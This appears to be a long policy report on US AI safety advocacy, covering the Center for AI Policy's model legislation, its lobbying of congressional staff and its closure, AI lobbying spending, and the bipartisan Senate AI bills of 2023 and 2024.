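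The largest change was in scope. The act exempted narrow AI and developers that spent less than $1 billion on training, which addressed Mowshowitz's complaint that 10^24 operations was too low a threshold. Renting enough Nvidia H100 chips for 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million, if each chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its peak speed, so the new threshold was roughly 700 times higher in dollar terms. By the same arithmetic, Grok 4's training run would have cost about $700 million. The act might have covered nobody in April 2025 if the $1 billion referred to a single final run, but it would have covered the largest laboratories if the figure included failed runs, experiments and earlier models.

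The midsize company with eleven filings would have had none. A larger developer with the same events might have needed three deployment permits, assuming new features and new users still required fresh approval. The announcement mentioned no permits for hardware, training or weights.

This addressed most of the complaint about repeated applications, but a deployment permit comes too late if a model escapes during training, and it may never apply if a company uses a dangerous model only internally. The new act did set minimum standards for physical security and cybersecurity at AI data centers, which would help prevent theft.

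The drafters also scaled back chip tracking. Under the 2024 draft, according to Chilson, anyone who bought, sold, gave away or transported even one covered chip without the right form would have committed a crime. The 2025 version kept only the quarterly reports from wholesalers of 100 or more chips. A seller could stay below that threshold and still sell 396 chips a year, far fewer than the 100,000 or more in the clusters that train the largest models.

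Mowshowitz had supported the principle behind the 2024 draft's liability rules but suspected that they went too far. They combined strict liability, which does not require victims to prove negligence, with possible punitive damages. A developer could not defend itself by showing that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the misalignment, though the draft made an exception for honest error. The 2025 version set out a standard of care and kept joint and several liability, under which victims can collect the full award from any party that shares responsibility. If a disaster caused $2 billion in damage and the maker of a faulty plug-in had only $50 million, a developer that was also at fault could owe the remaining $1.95 billion.

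The $1 billion minimum for private suits considerably limited the new right to sue. Only "tangible" damages counted toward it. If that means financial losses such as medical bills and lost wages, and these average $2 million for each person killed, a disaster with no property damage would have to kill 500 people before their families could sue. The state bills that CSIS examined set the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 to 100 deaths. In disasters below the $1 billion minimum, families would have depended on federal officials choosing to sue.

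Emergency powers stayed in the bill, now with compensation for innocent parties.

The rewrite did not resolve Mowshowitz's central objection. An auditor told to certify that safeguards are adequate has little more guidance than a panel with a rubric, unless someone defines "adequate." The government office could still refuse an application because it was not satisfied, which would give a company out of favor with the administration reason to worry. The private audit would at least give such a company an independent document to show a judge.

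### The cost estimate and the smaller pieces

The group published a cost estimate with the 2025 act. Congressional aides can use such an estimate because the Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost only after a committee has approved it. Green-Lowe credited Claudia Wilson, an economist on his staff who had worked at Boston Consulting Group and the OECD, with helping to estimate the direct and indirect costs of the group's policies to companies.

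For the companies covered, audit fees would probably matter less than delay. A $10 million audit would add at most 1 percent to a training budget of $1 billion or more. The three weeks of extra testing that Green-Lowe mentions elsewhere would postpone about $115 million in revenue for a new model earning $2 billion a year. The government would have to pay for reviewers who could otherwise work for the companies they review, and for analysts to interpret the chip reports.

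The Center for AI Policy did not expect Congress to adopt the whole package. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) called the act ambitious by the standards of Congress in mid-2025, but "something like the minimum" needed to protect humanity. The group offered to help any office split off a portion or write a compromise, and it did not insist on having its name attached. For offices that found even a portion or compromise too much, its 2025 Action Plan offered three "bite-sized" policies.

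Several parts of the full drafts could work alone, without a permit system, including whistleblower protection, security standards for data centers, and a team of experts to track AI trends and warn the rest of the government. An aide can explain any of these to a member of Congress in a few minutes, and the member can support them without accepting that AI might escape human control. But none would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and preventing such releases was the main purpose of both full drafts.

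### What other groups have written

Green-Lowe wrote in spring 2025 that neither Congress nor any other organization had matched the group's comprehensive bill. Other advocates had mostly published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute (2023) had proposed a tiered scheme a few months before the first Center for AI Policy draft. Systems that showed early signs of dangerous capabilities would have to be registered with a national authority and undergo government safety audits. The next tier, for systems that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, had a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the Center for AI Policy's first threshold.

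An undated U.S. policy brief from ControlAI is closer to the 2024 draft. It proposes a regulator with a three-tier licensing system and would require developers to get a license to train any model with more than 10^25 operations. The three thresholds, each ten times the one before, show that even people who wanted the government to approve frontier models in advance agreed little on where danger begins.

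By 2026 the Future of Life Institute was writing complete bills, though for state legislatures. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) treats frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, a legal category long applied to blasting with explosives. A developer whose model caused a catastrophe would be liable no matter how careful it had been. A companion text, *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), classifies frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and lists factors for deciding whether a model is defective. Victims would have to show that the model was defective, but courts already know this kind of claim from cases about faulty cars.

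Like the Center for AI Policy's drafts, the product liability bill includes joint and several liability. Both Future of Life Institute bills rely on courts to judge harm after it happens. They would do less about a disaster so large that the developer could not pay for the damage, and a federal law that overrode state liability rules could cancel them.

In August 2026, ARI published a blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, built around three governance functions that ARI thinks any federal proposal should include. ARI claims in it that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." If that is accurate, companies already faced the unpredictability that Mowshowitz had feared from the 2024 draft, without the draft's 60-day target or appeals board. A permit law with written standards would then look less burdensome than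 it did in 2024.

People outside the safety groups also draft federal bills. Ball, a policy writer who worked in the Trump White House in 2025, drafted a statute that year that pairs transparency duties for frontier developers with a three-year national "learning period" that would block some state AI laws. His definitions distinguish between releasing only a model's weights, releasing its code and data as well, hosting it online, and running it on a user's device. The Center for AI Policy's first draft needed similar distinctions because its rubric assumed that a developer kept control of its model. Ball's bill would restrict developers far less than the Center's, and a legislator who mainly wanted to stop state regulation could support it.

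### A bill without a sponsor

No member of Congress introduced either of the Center for AI Policy's bills. Green-Lowe still called the model legislation his group's most important document, because it gave policymakers something concrete to discuss and improve. The Senate frameworks of 2023 and 2024 were one and two pages long, while the model bill specified how a permit would work and who would pay for a disaster, so aides could debate those details.

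Writing the bill also prepared the group to edit other people's legislation. Green-Lowe reported that three congressional offices accepted its edits to their own AI bills. The changes included stronger powers for a safety office, protection for officials' financial independence and a better choice of agency, all issues the group had already faced in its own draft. He did not name the offices, citing Washington custom, so outsiders cannot check the claim. None of the edited bills passed.

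The full text also had drawbacks. Chilson used it against California's SB 1047, a separate bill with a different sponsor, which he called "deceptively milder" and grouped with the federal draft as the work of one radical faction. SB 1047 was moving through the California legislature at the time, so a draft that nobody in Congress had taken up was being used against a bill that might pass. Mowshowitz, by contrast, wrote that the draft had made a law of this type much more likely. Neither man offered a way to measure the draft's effect.

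Green-Lowe's strongest argument for drafting a complete bill was that it would be ready the next time Congress became alarmed about AI. When warnings from prominent AI researchers and executives alarmed Congress in spring 2023, he wrote, the safety movement had no concrete policy to offer and no network to promote one. His group ran out of money in 2025, before another such moment came, and aides who read the bill after that could no longer call its drafters.

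The House discussion draft of June 2026 also relied on private auditors under federal oversight, though without the power to block a release. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because other groups were promoting audits too. The Center for AI Policy had told congressional offices that they could use its work without credit, so any borrowing would be hard to trace.

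## Meeting members of Congress and their staff

Advocacy groups get draft bills to the few people in Congress who could use them mostly through half-hour meetings with aides. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, gives a beginner's account of these meetings. Akash was working on AI governance at the Center for AI Safety when he went to Washington in May 2023, with little policy experience. He had first consulted 10 to 20 people in the field. Most of them had never spoken to a congressional aide, and one prominent figure told him not to go. By the end of June he had held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff.

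### Getting in the door

Akash sent a short mass email to aides who handled technology policy. He named his employer, described its work in a line or two, and mentioned that he was preparing a response to the Commerce Department's request for comments on AI accountability. Many replied. He attributed much of this to timing, since AI was suddenly a hot subject that few aides knew much about. He doubted he could have gotten as many meetings on any other issue.

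Advocates who cold-email congressional offices now compete with more lobbyists. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that more than 100 newcomers hired lobbyists on AI in the first quarter of 2026. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* reports that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked at least partly on AI in 2025.

Advocates hire people whom aides already know. The Center for AI Policy employed a former legislative director for a Florida Republican and a former technology adviser to a California Democrat. It also paid outside lobbyists for about two quarters. They included a former chief of staff to two House members and a former staff member of the Rules Committee, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*. In its filing for the third quarter of 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation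 (2024) named two lobbyists of its own, a former chief of staff to Sen. Amy Klobuchar (D-Minn.) and a former chief economist of the Senate homeland security committee.

Green-Lowe wrote that aides who had seen his group in the news were more likely to accept a meeting and to come with an open mind.

### The half hour

Akash met aides in their offices or by video call. Most were legislative assistants or legislative correspondents, the junior aides who answer much of the mail, and a few were legislative directors. He began by asking whether they had questions about AI, but they usually preferred that he start. He introduced himself and his employer. After May 30 he also cited the Center for AI Safety's new one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which he had helped draft. He said he was worried about global security risks, outlined a few ideas for regulation, and stopped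 for questions.

Some aides needed the basics explained, such as what a large language model is. Others asked about extinction, about deepfakes, or about how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China. The best meetings were the ones where aides described what their own office was doing. In about one office in ten, the aide told him the member was thinking of introducing AI legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. Many asked to see his draft bill, but he didn't have one. He later helped the founders of the Center for AI Policy write theirs.

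He had expected aides to laugh at the idea of extinction, but few did. Many said they were worried and glad that somebody was working on it, but they had no plans to work on it themselves. He usually listed loss of control over AI among other dangers and seldom stressed it, which he later regretted. Green-Lowe, whose group began its own meetings that summer, was startled by how many aides had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe.

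Halfway through the trip, Akash started leaving behind a printed page that described his employer and summarized his proposals. He wished he had done so from the beginning, and that he had also brought business cards and a short piece of draft legislation. He thought his formal comment to the Commerce Department, at more than 20 pages, was much too long. Aides may now read a chatbot's summary of a bill before they meet its drafters. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes a survey of 2,060 senior staffers in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, in which 27 percent said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent a year earlier.

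Akash sent the finished comment to everyone he had met and wrote personally to the most interested. Because aides are polite to nearly all visitors, he judged the meetings by what the aides did afterward. Some sent him work their offices were drafting or introduced him to colleagues, and he met two members of Congress this way. He counted about four aides, one Republican and three Democrats, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to move legislation. That is 6 to 8 percent of his meetings, and he thought most of the trip's value came from finding such people.

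### The missing committees

A commenter who had tried to do policy work in Washington in 2018 noticed that Akash never mentioned committees or their chairs. The commenter thought that a fifth of the members hold more than four-fifths of the power, and that the least powerful half are the easiest to meet. Those members' aides see as many visitors as they can and make each one feel heard, partly to hide how little the office can do. If the commenter is right, the meetings that seem friendliest to a newcomer may be the least valuable.

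Akash agreed that committees matter a great deal to anyone pushing a specific bill. He said an advocate can usually identify one to three committees in each chamber that an AI bill might go to. The advocate then wants a chair who likes the bill and at least one committee member who will keep asking colleagues to take it up.

The criticism is less damaging to his own trip, which was partly meant to find out how offices thought about AI, than to groups that report their meetings as a single total. In such a total, a half-hour meeting with the staff director of House Energy and Commerce counts the same as one with a junior aide to a member on no relevant committee. Green-Lowe wrote that his group routinely met legislative directors and committee counsels, but he didn't say how many of its meetings were with them.

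### Briefings, demonstrations and constituents

An aide who ignores a request for a meeting may still come to a panel on a subject the office already handles. The Center for AI Policy held eight briefings in Congress, on topics such as education, cybersecurity and the workforce, and reached more than 150 staffers. It invited speakers who disagreed with one another and released a report with each briefing. Green-Lowe said the main purpose was to meet aides who didn't know the group. A panel on AI and music raises the danger of human extinction only indirectly, but he found that close attention to any aspect of AI tended to bring out its more threatening risks.

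The group also held happy hours for aides and AI researchers. Congressional ethics rules generally stop an organization that employs lobbyists from buying an aide dinner, but they allow light refreshments at a reception.

In February 2025 the group brought 14 university AI safety teams to Capitol Hill for a demonstration day. The students showed aides interactive examples of AI risks so that the aides could judge some claims about the technology for themselves. Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, toured the exhibits for half an hour. The student network grew to 25 colleges, and the group began recruiting in national associations of teachers, social workers and firefighters. The group hoped to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that fall, but it shut down before then.

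Volunteers help because offices want to know whom a visitor represents. Green-Lowe wrote that when the group had nobody assigned to organizing, offices asked pointed questions about what part of the public it spoke for, and it lost credibility when it couldn't answer well. He thought 20 campus groups together were harder to dismiss than a single one, which might look naive.

Aides also kept asking what other organizations thought of a proposal. Most offices want to support only bills that might pass, and a bill's chances depend partly on who supports and opposes it. The group therefore talked regularly with AI ethics advocates, open-source developers and copyright holders such as the recording industry, so it could report their views accurately even when they disagreed with the group.

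The group also endorsed about a dozen bills itself. Three sponsors quoted it in their press releases, and the House Science Committee linked to several of its endorsements. The group was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. An endorsement takes little effort, but it gives the sponsor something to show colleagues and gives the group a reason to call the sponsor again.

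### Testing the claim of quarterly meetings

Green-Lowe wrote in May 2025 that his group met about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. The group had held 406 meetings in about 23 months, or about 210 a year, which is enough to see roughly 50 offices once a quarter. The pace may have risen as the staff grew, but even if all 406 had taken place in the final year, they would have covered only about 100 offices quarterly. Congress has 535 voting members and, by Green-Lowe's count, about 250 committees and subcommittees. To see all of these every quarter, his two lobbyists would each have needed about six meetings every working day.

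The claim could still be true if few aides work on AI policy. Akash estimated that one office in ten was considering a serious role in AI legislation. That would be about 54 offices across Congress, which is close to what the group could cover. But the aides he met had chosen to answer an email about AI, so his sample probably overstates the interest. The group also estimated that an average aide has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Four half-hour meetings would take several times that long, which also suggests that the group was meeting a small number of specialists.

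The group's results are harder to test, including the edits that three unnamed offices reportedly accepted. Those offices' bills failed, which Green-Lowe blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He also said that several offices had invited the group to suggest provisions for annual defense and spending bills. Rep. Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican the group had endorsed, wrote to AI executives about their voluntary security commitments, and Green-Lowe thought his wording echoed the group's candidate survey.

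He took the repeat meetings with senior aides as evidence that those aides would call on the group after an AI disaster. After the group closed, a former employee wrote that its staff did not really know what impact they had had.

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The group needed about $1.6 million a year for its staff of ten, and in May 2025 it had about $150,000, enough for a little more than a month. A year earlier, several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe had spent about 80 hours recruiting each new employee but only about one hour raising the money to pay that person for a year. He hired people assuming that fundraising would stay this easy, and then funding fell by more than half.

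He named eight funders that had refused, including Longview Philanthropy and Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work. By his account, none offered a specific criticism. Some said they had more promising uses for the money, some that politics no longer seemed an effective route to AI safety, and some that third parties had advised them against funding his group. This account comes from a rejected applicant, and funders often give polite reasons for refusing.

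The former employee put more of the blame on the group itself. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. It then hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that did not suit them, and lacked technical expertise. The staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding team members left early. The former employee had at first blamed funders' general reluctance to pay for advocacy, but several people familiar with AI safety funding said the group's own shortcomings mattered more.

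Green-Lowe criticizes funders more broadly in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a seven-post series. He estimates that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate and argues that the ratio is backwards. He partly blames grant-makers, who he says come mostly from academic research and evaluate proposals too informally. Tax law makes the problem worse, because donors cannot deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4) organization, and many foundations cannot give to one at all. A government relations professional who commented on his appeal suggested that press coverage linking AI safety groups to their donors had made prominent donors more cautious, but did not know whether this had affected the Center for AI Policy.

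Reluctance to fund advocacy can't fully explain why most funders passed over the Center for AI Policy in 2025. Open Philanthropy recommended a significant contribution to ARI, which does the same kind of work with a broader and more moderate agenda. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor in the field, had backed the Center more than once. Funders seem to have preferred other advocacy groups. It is harder to tell whether they objected to the Center's management or to its ambitious demands, because no other group in the field was lobbying Congress for such an ambitious bill.

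### Practice in 2025 and 2026

ControlAI once lobbied Congress on deepfakes but now supports only policies that address extinction. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Control AI* shows that by mid-2024 its outside lobbyists had listed three bills, all on deepfakes or faked likenesses. One of these lobbyists had worked for John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, when he was in the House. ControlAI's American arm registered to lobby on its own behalf in July 2025 and added an outside firm in March 2026. ControlAI reports how many people it has briefed, while the Center for AI Policy counted meetings, so their totals are not comparable.

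PauseAI US, which wants a global treaty against building superhuman AI, relies more on volunteers. By 2025 it had at least 15 local groups that taught people how to contact their representatives and meet them in their home districts. By then it had also held more than 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers. Meeting in the district avoids the time pressure of Washington, and the member hears from a voter. The AI Policy Network presents advanced AI to members as a national security problem. Mark Beall, who leads its lobbying, worked on AI at the Defense Department.

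ARI has relied more on professional lobbyists. It hired three established lobbying firms and, in January 2026, a fourth whose two lobbyists had no congressional experience, according to Legis1, a company that sells data on Congress. Legis1 interpreted the fourth hire as a choice to prioritize technical expertise, but lacking congressional experience doesn't mean the lobbyists have technical knowledge. Encode also uses an outside firm, TheGroup DC, according to Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*.

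### Spending by safety groups and AI companies

Organizations that employ lobbyists and spend more than a small amount on lobbying must report the total to Congress every quarter. They list the subjects and often the bills they lobbied on, but do not have to disclose which side they took. The figures in the table come from ARI's own filing, news reports, and third-party tallies of other filings. They cover different periods, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

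| Organization | Period | Reported lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | First quarter of 2026 | $7.1 million | Axios |
| Amazon | First quarter of 2026 | $4.4 million | Axios |
| Nvidia | Third quarter of 2026 | $2.15 million | Infobae |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | $2.11 million | Infobae |
| OpenAI | Third quarter of 2026 | $1.53 million | Infobae |
| ARI | Third quarter of 2024 | $230,000 | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
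| ARI | April 2024 to early 2026 | $2.81 million | Legis1 |
| Encode | Three filings | $90,000 | Congress.wiki |

If ARI spread its $2.81 million evenly, it spent about $350,000 to $400,000 a quarter. Anthropic reported spending five to six times as much for the third quarter of 2026, and Meta spent about 18 to 20 times as much in the first quarter. Legis1 also lists $980,000 for ARI's first three outside firms, which the $2.81 million may or may not include.

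Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) takes the $7.5 million in its headline from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, but the three companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million. The filings are also hard to compare because Nvidia used the tax code's definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the one in the lobbying law.

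AI laboratories' lobbying has grown quickly. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $1.6 million, about what the Center for AI Policy needed for a year. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) puts Anthropic's total for the first half of 2026 at $3.53 million and OpenAI's at $2.22 million. Anthropic spent $5.64 million in the first nine months of 2026, twice ARI's total for about two years.

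Estimates for the whole industry are much larger but less precise. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) found that lobbying firms took in almost $92 million from AI-related clients in the first three quarters of 2025. That total excludes companies' in-house lobbyists, but it can include the full fee for a filing that listed AI among several subjects, and the search also covered robotics and self-driving cars. Oprysko reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, well above Bloomberg Government's quarterly average of $31 million, so the two counts probably measure different things.

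The money buys experience, which safety groups can afford little of. OpenAI is a client of DLA Piper, whose head of AI policy was the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus. Former Sen. Richard Burr, who once chaired the Intelligence Committee, also works there.

Anthropic has circulated its own safety bill, and its lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 covered AI safety standards and export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore went too far when he told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability. Much company lobbying also concerns other matters. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's issues included military procurement, the subject of its dispute with the Pentagon, and OpenAI's included copyright. Total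 company spending is thus higher than the amount spent opposing safety legislation, although no one can work out the actual share from the filings.

The filings also omit much of what safety groups spend on research, events and organizing. The former Center for AI Policy employee guessed that donors gave about $20 million a year to direct advocacy on AI safety, with a very wide margin of error. Companies also have large unreported costs, and election spending is reported separately. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) found that the two largest AI political action committees had spent at least $44 million on 40 congressional candidates by the end of June and raised more than $200 million.

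## Finding sponsors: the bipartisan Senate proposals of 2023 and 2024

The most useful sponsor for a group with a finished bill is a senator on the committee that will receive it. In 2023 and 2024, the Senate referred three major bipartisan AI bills to its Commerce Committee. The committee approved the two whose lead sponsors were members. The third, led by Mitt Romney, who was not a member, did not advance past introduction.

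A sponsor also needs a partner in the other party. Democrats held 51 seats in that Congress, counting independents, so cloture required at least nine Republican votes. A partner on the same committee helps both at markup and on the floor.

The text also has to get through committee markup. A framework can attract signatures because it leaves the hard choices open, but a committee cannot vote on a framework. Once a bill exists, lawyers for the affected companies read its definitions, and any office that dislikes the new regulator can offer an amendment.

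### Blumenthal and Hawley's one page

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, were the chair and ranking member of the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, where the researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio testified in July 2023. The subcommittee could hold hearings on AI, but the Commerce Committee would probably have handled a bill to create a licensing agency.

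The framework that Senator Blumenthal's office published that September would have required companies to register with a new independent body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have needed programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could have audited applicants and shared enforcement with state attorneys general, and its staff would have faced strict conflict-of-interest rules.

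The senators wanted to let both the regulator and private individuals sue AI companies over privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms. They also wanted to clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI. In addition, they called for export controls, labels on deepfakes, a public database of incidents, and a right to human review of adverse decisions.

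The framework set no compute threshold or penalties and didn't specify what to test for. It mostly named harms that were already happening, such as fake sexual images and election interference. It didn't mention mass-casualty weapons or loss of control, though a licensing body could have tested for both. CSET, a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, noted that its executive director had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. It added that licensing AI firms properly would first require defining the key elements.

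Blumenthal told a Connecticut news outlet that he hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). He and Hawley did not publish one during that Congress. Their next joint attempt, a bill on mandatory testing, came two years later.

### Schumer's forums and the two reports

Majority Leader Chuck Schumer separately held nine closed AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023 with Sens. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The guests were executives, academics, union leaders and civil rights advocates, who also submitted written statements. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first forum at the Capitol. Hawley stayed away, objecting to a private meeting between senators and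 the companies they might regulate.

A few guests came from the safety field. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, attended the second forum, which was about innovation. On December 6, Schumer devoted a session to "Risk, Alignment and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios." The guests included Russell, MIRI chief executive Malo Bourgon, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, and Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Prominent skeptics also attended, including the computer scientist Andrew Ng and the investor Martin Casado. In his written statement, as MIRI (2024) later summarized it, Bourgon said there was a significant chance that smarter-than-human AI would threaten humanity's existence unless people handled it with extreme care.

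The four senators published their roadmap on May 15, 2024. Its best-known recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defense AI research to at least $32 billion a year. On severe risks, it asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before release, and to estimate how likely artificial general intelligence was and how dangerous it would be. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) judged that the roadmap largely sidestepped the threat to humans. Green-Lowe complained that it mentioned existential risk only to dismiss it, but this overlooks the two requests to committees. Those requests were for study, however, and the roadmap left each committee to write its own bill.

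A House task force led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, published a 273-page report with 89 recommendations in December 2024. The report advised Congress to regulate step by step, mostly through the agencies that already oversee each industry, and did not recommend licensing frontier models. An advocate could cite either report as evidence that Congress took AI seriously, but not that it wanted to stop a dangerous release.

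### Romney's framework becomes a bill

Four weeks before the roadmap appeared, Romney, Jack Reed (a Rhode Island Democrat), Jerry Moran (a Kansas Republican) and Angus King (a Maine independent) sent Schumer's group a more specific proposal. Their letter and framework (Office of Senator Reed, 2024) dealt only with AI that could help someone make biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The framework covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or built for work in one of those fields.

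Companies selling or renting large amounts of computing power would have had to report big customers and verify their identities. Developers would have had to notify the government before a training run and get a license before release. Licenses could have been tiered, so that a low-risk model might be released with open weights and a riskier one only to vetted customers.

The senators proposed four possible regulators: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or an interagency body like CFIUS, which reviews foreign investments for security risks. The choice of regulator influences which committee gets the bill. Choosing the Energy Department would probably have sent it to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, where King sat. The senators chose Commerce, and Moran was the only one of them on the Commerce Committee.

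Safety researchers influenced the framework mainly through published work. The letter cites studies from RAND and from people affiliated with MIT, Harvard and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, along with Casagrande's statement to the December forum. A month after the letter, MIRI sent its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). MIRI praised the senators but asked them to widen the framework to cover AI that people cannot control, which could cause a catastrophe even if its users meant well.

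The senators did not make that change. On December 19, 2024, they and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill kept the 10^26 threshold and barred the government from requiring tests for risks other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber ones. It may not have covered any model that existed then, but Grok 3, which exceeds the threshold, came out two months later.

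The act would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by an under secretary whom the Senate would confirm. Review of a new model would have worked like this:

1. The office designs an evaluation and sets a baseline, which is how well a person could create such a threat without a frontier model.
2. The developer runs the evaluation itself and sends in the results with a notice that it wants to deploy.
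3. The under secretary may open a review, which must end within 90 days.
4. If the model's safeguards are insufficient, the under secretary may prohibit deployment and must explain why.
5. The developer may ask for a second review and may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each with its own 90-day limit.

A company that lost the first review and then used both remedies in turn could wait about nine months for a final answer.

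The bill replaced the framework's license with a power to object. The sponsors' announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, promised a "presumption of approval" and called the evaluation a "take-home test." If an understaffed office had failed to act, the model could have been released, whereas a license requirement would have delayed it. The bill's text doesn't state that a developer must wait during a review, although the Commerce Secretary could have set timelines by regulation.

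The definitions had a more basic problem. They covered a model only if it was "accessible to users in the United States," but the evaluation was supposed to happen before deployment, when a model normally has no users. A company could have argued that its unreleased model was not yet covered and so did not need to be tested. The drafters clearly meant to cover such models, and one amendment during markup could have fixed the wording.

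The act also required owners of the largest data centers to report the centers' locations. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second, roughly 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on the number format counted. A site that size, running at 40 percent of its peak, could train a covered model in about a month. A site a tenth as large could do it in under ten months and would not have had to report. Chip sellers and cloud providers had to check only foreign customers, so a domestic group could have rented the computing power without being checked.

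The penalties were heavier than in most later proposals. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model faced up to 10 years in prison, and breaking any other rule could cost up to $1 million a day. The bill authorized $50 million for the office and let it hire up to 50 people outside normal civil service rules. The office could not raise the compute threshold, and Commerce could only recommend changes to Congress every two years.

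Two safety groups immediately backed the bill. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the Center for AI Policy called it the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation supported it as the first detailed bill to focus exclusively on extreme risks from frontier AI. Green-Lowe, of the Center for AI Policy, later criticized the bill for ignoring both misaligned AI and the danger that AI could upset the global balance of power. The center had endorsed the bill even though its concern about misaligned AI is what separates its agenda from ordinary national security policy.

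The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and no later action is recorded. The Congress ended 15 days later, and Romney retired at the same time. He had called the bill a starting point for discussion by the next Congress and the incoming administration, so he presumably did not expect it to pass in those two weeks.

### Two bills that cleared committee

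John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had a better starting position because they and the four colleagues who joined them in introducing their bill all sat on the Commerce Committee. The *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, introduced on November 15, 2023, would have regulated AI by its use, regardless of how much computing power went into training it. It defined "high-impact" systems as those that make decisions about people's access to things such as housing, jobs, credit or health care, and "critical-impact" systems as those used in biometric identification without consent, in running critical infrastructure, or in criminal justice.

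A company deploying a high-impact system would have had to file a transparency report with the Commerce Department before launch and every year after that. For a critical-impact system, it would have had to file a detailed risk assessment and certify its own compliance with testing standards, which Commerce would have written after consulting an industry advisory committee. Large online platforms would have had to tell users when AI generated what they saw. A company that missed a report or a notice to users would have had 15 days to correct the failure before Commerce could take enforcement action.

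The developer of a frontier model would have had to supply information if a customer used the model to screen job applicants, for example, but none of these duties would have applied merely because the model could help someone design a pathogen. The provision closest to safety research instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, to study how to detect and limit anomalous behavior in AI systems.

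The committee approved the bill on July 31, 2024, after substantially changing its scope in markup. The original definition of "significant risk" required harm that was severe, intense, probable and long-lasting all at once. The rewrite accepted any harm that was severe or long-lasting, or a high probability of substantial harm, which would have covered many more systems. But it narrowed the duty to notify users, which had originally covered search engines, to platforms that mainly host users' own posts. A search engine that answers questions with AI-written summaries would therefore have been exempt from that duty.

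IBM endorsed the bill, and IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, called it balanced in a collection of quotations published by Senator Thune's office. Safety groups had less reason to endorse it. The bill is not in the partial list of endorsements in Kraus's *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the Center for AI Policy's last regular newsletter, published when the group closed. On the day of the committee vote, Thune asked Schumer to bring the bill to the floor, according to *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), a release from his office. The committee did not formally report the bill until December 18, when it was placed on the Senate's calendar of bills awaiting floor action. It expired 16 days later, as Thune became majority leader and gained control of the schedule.

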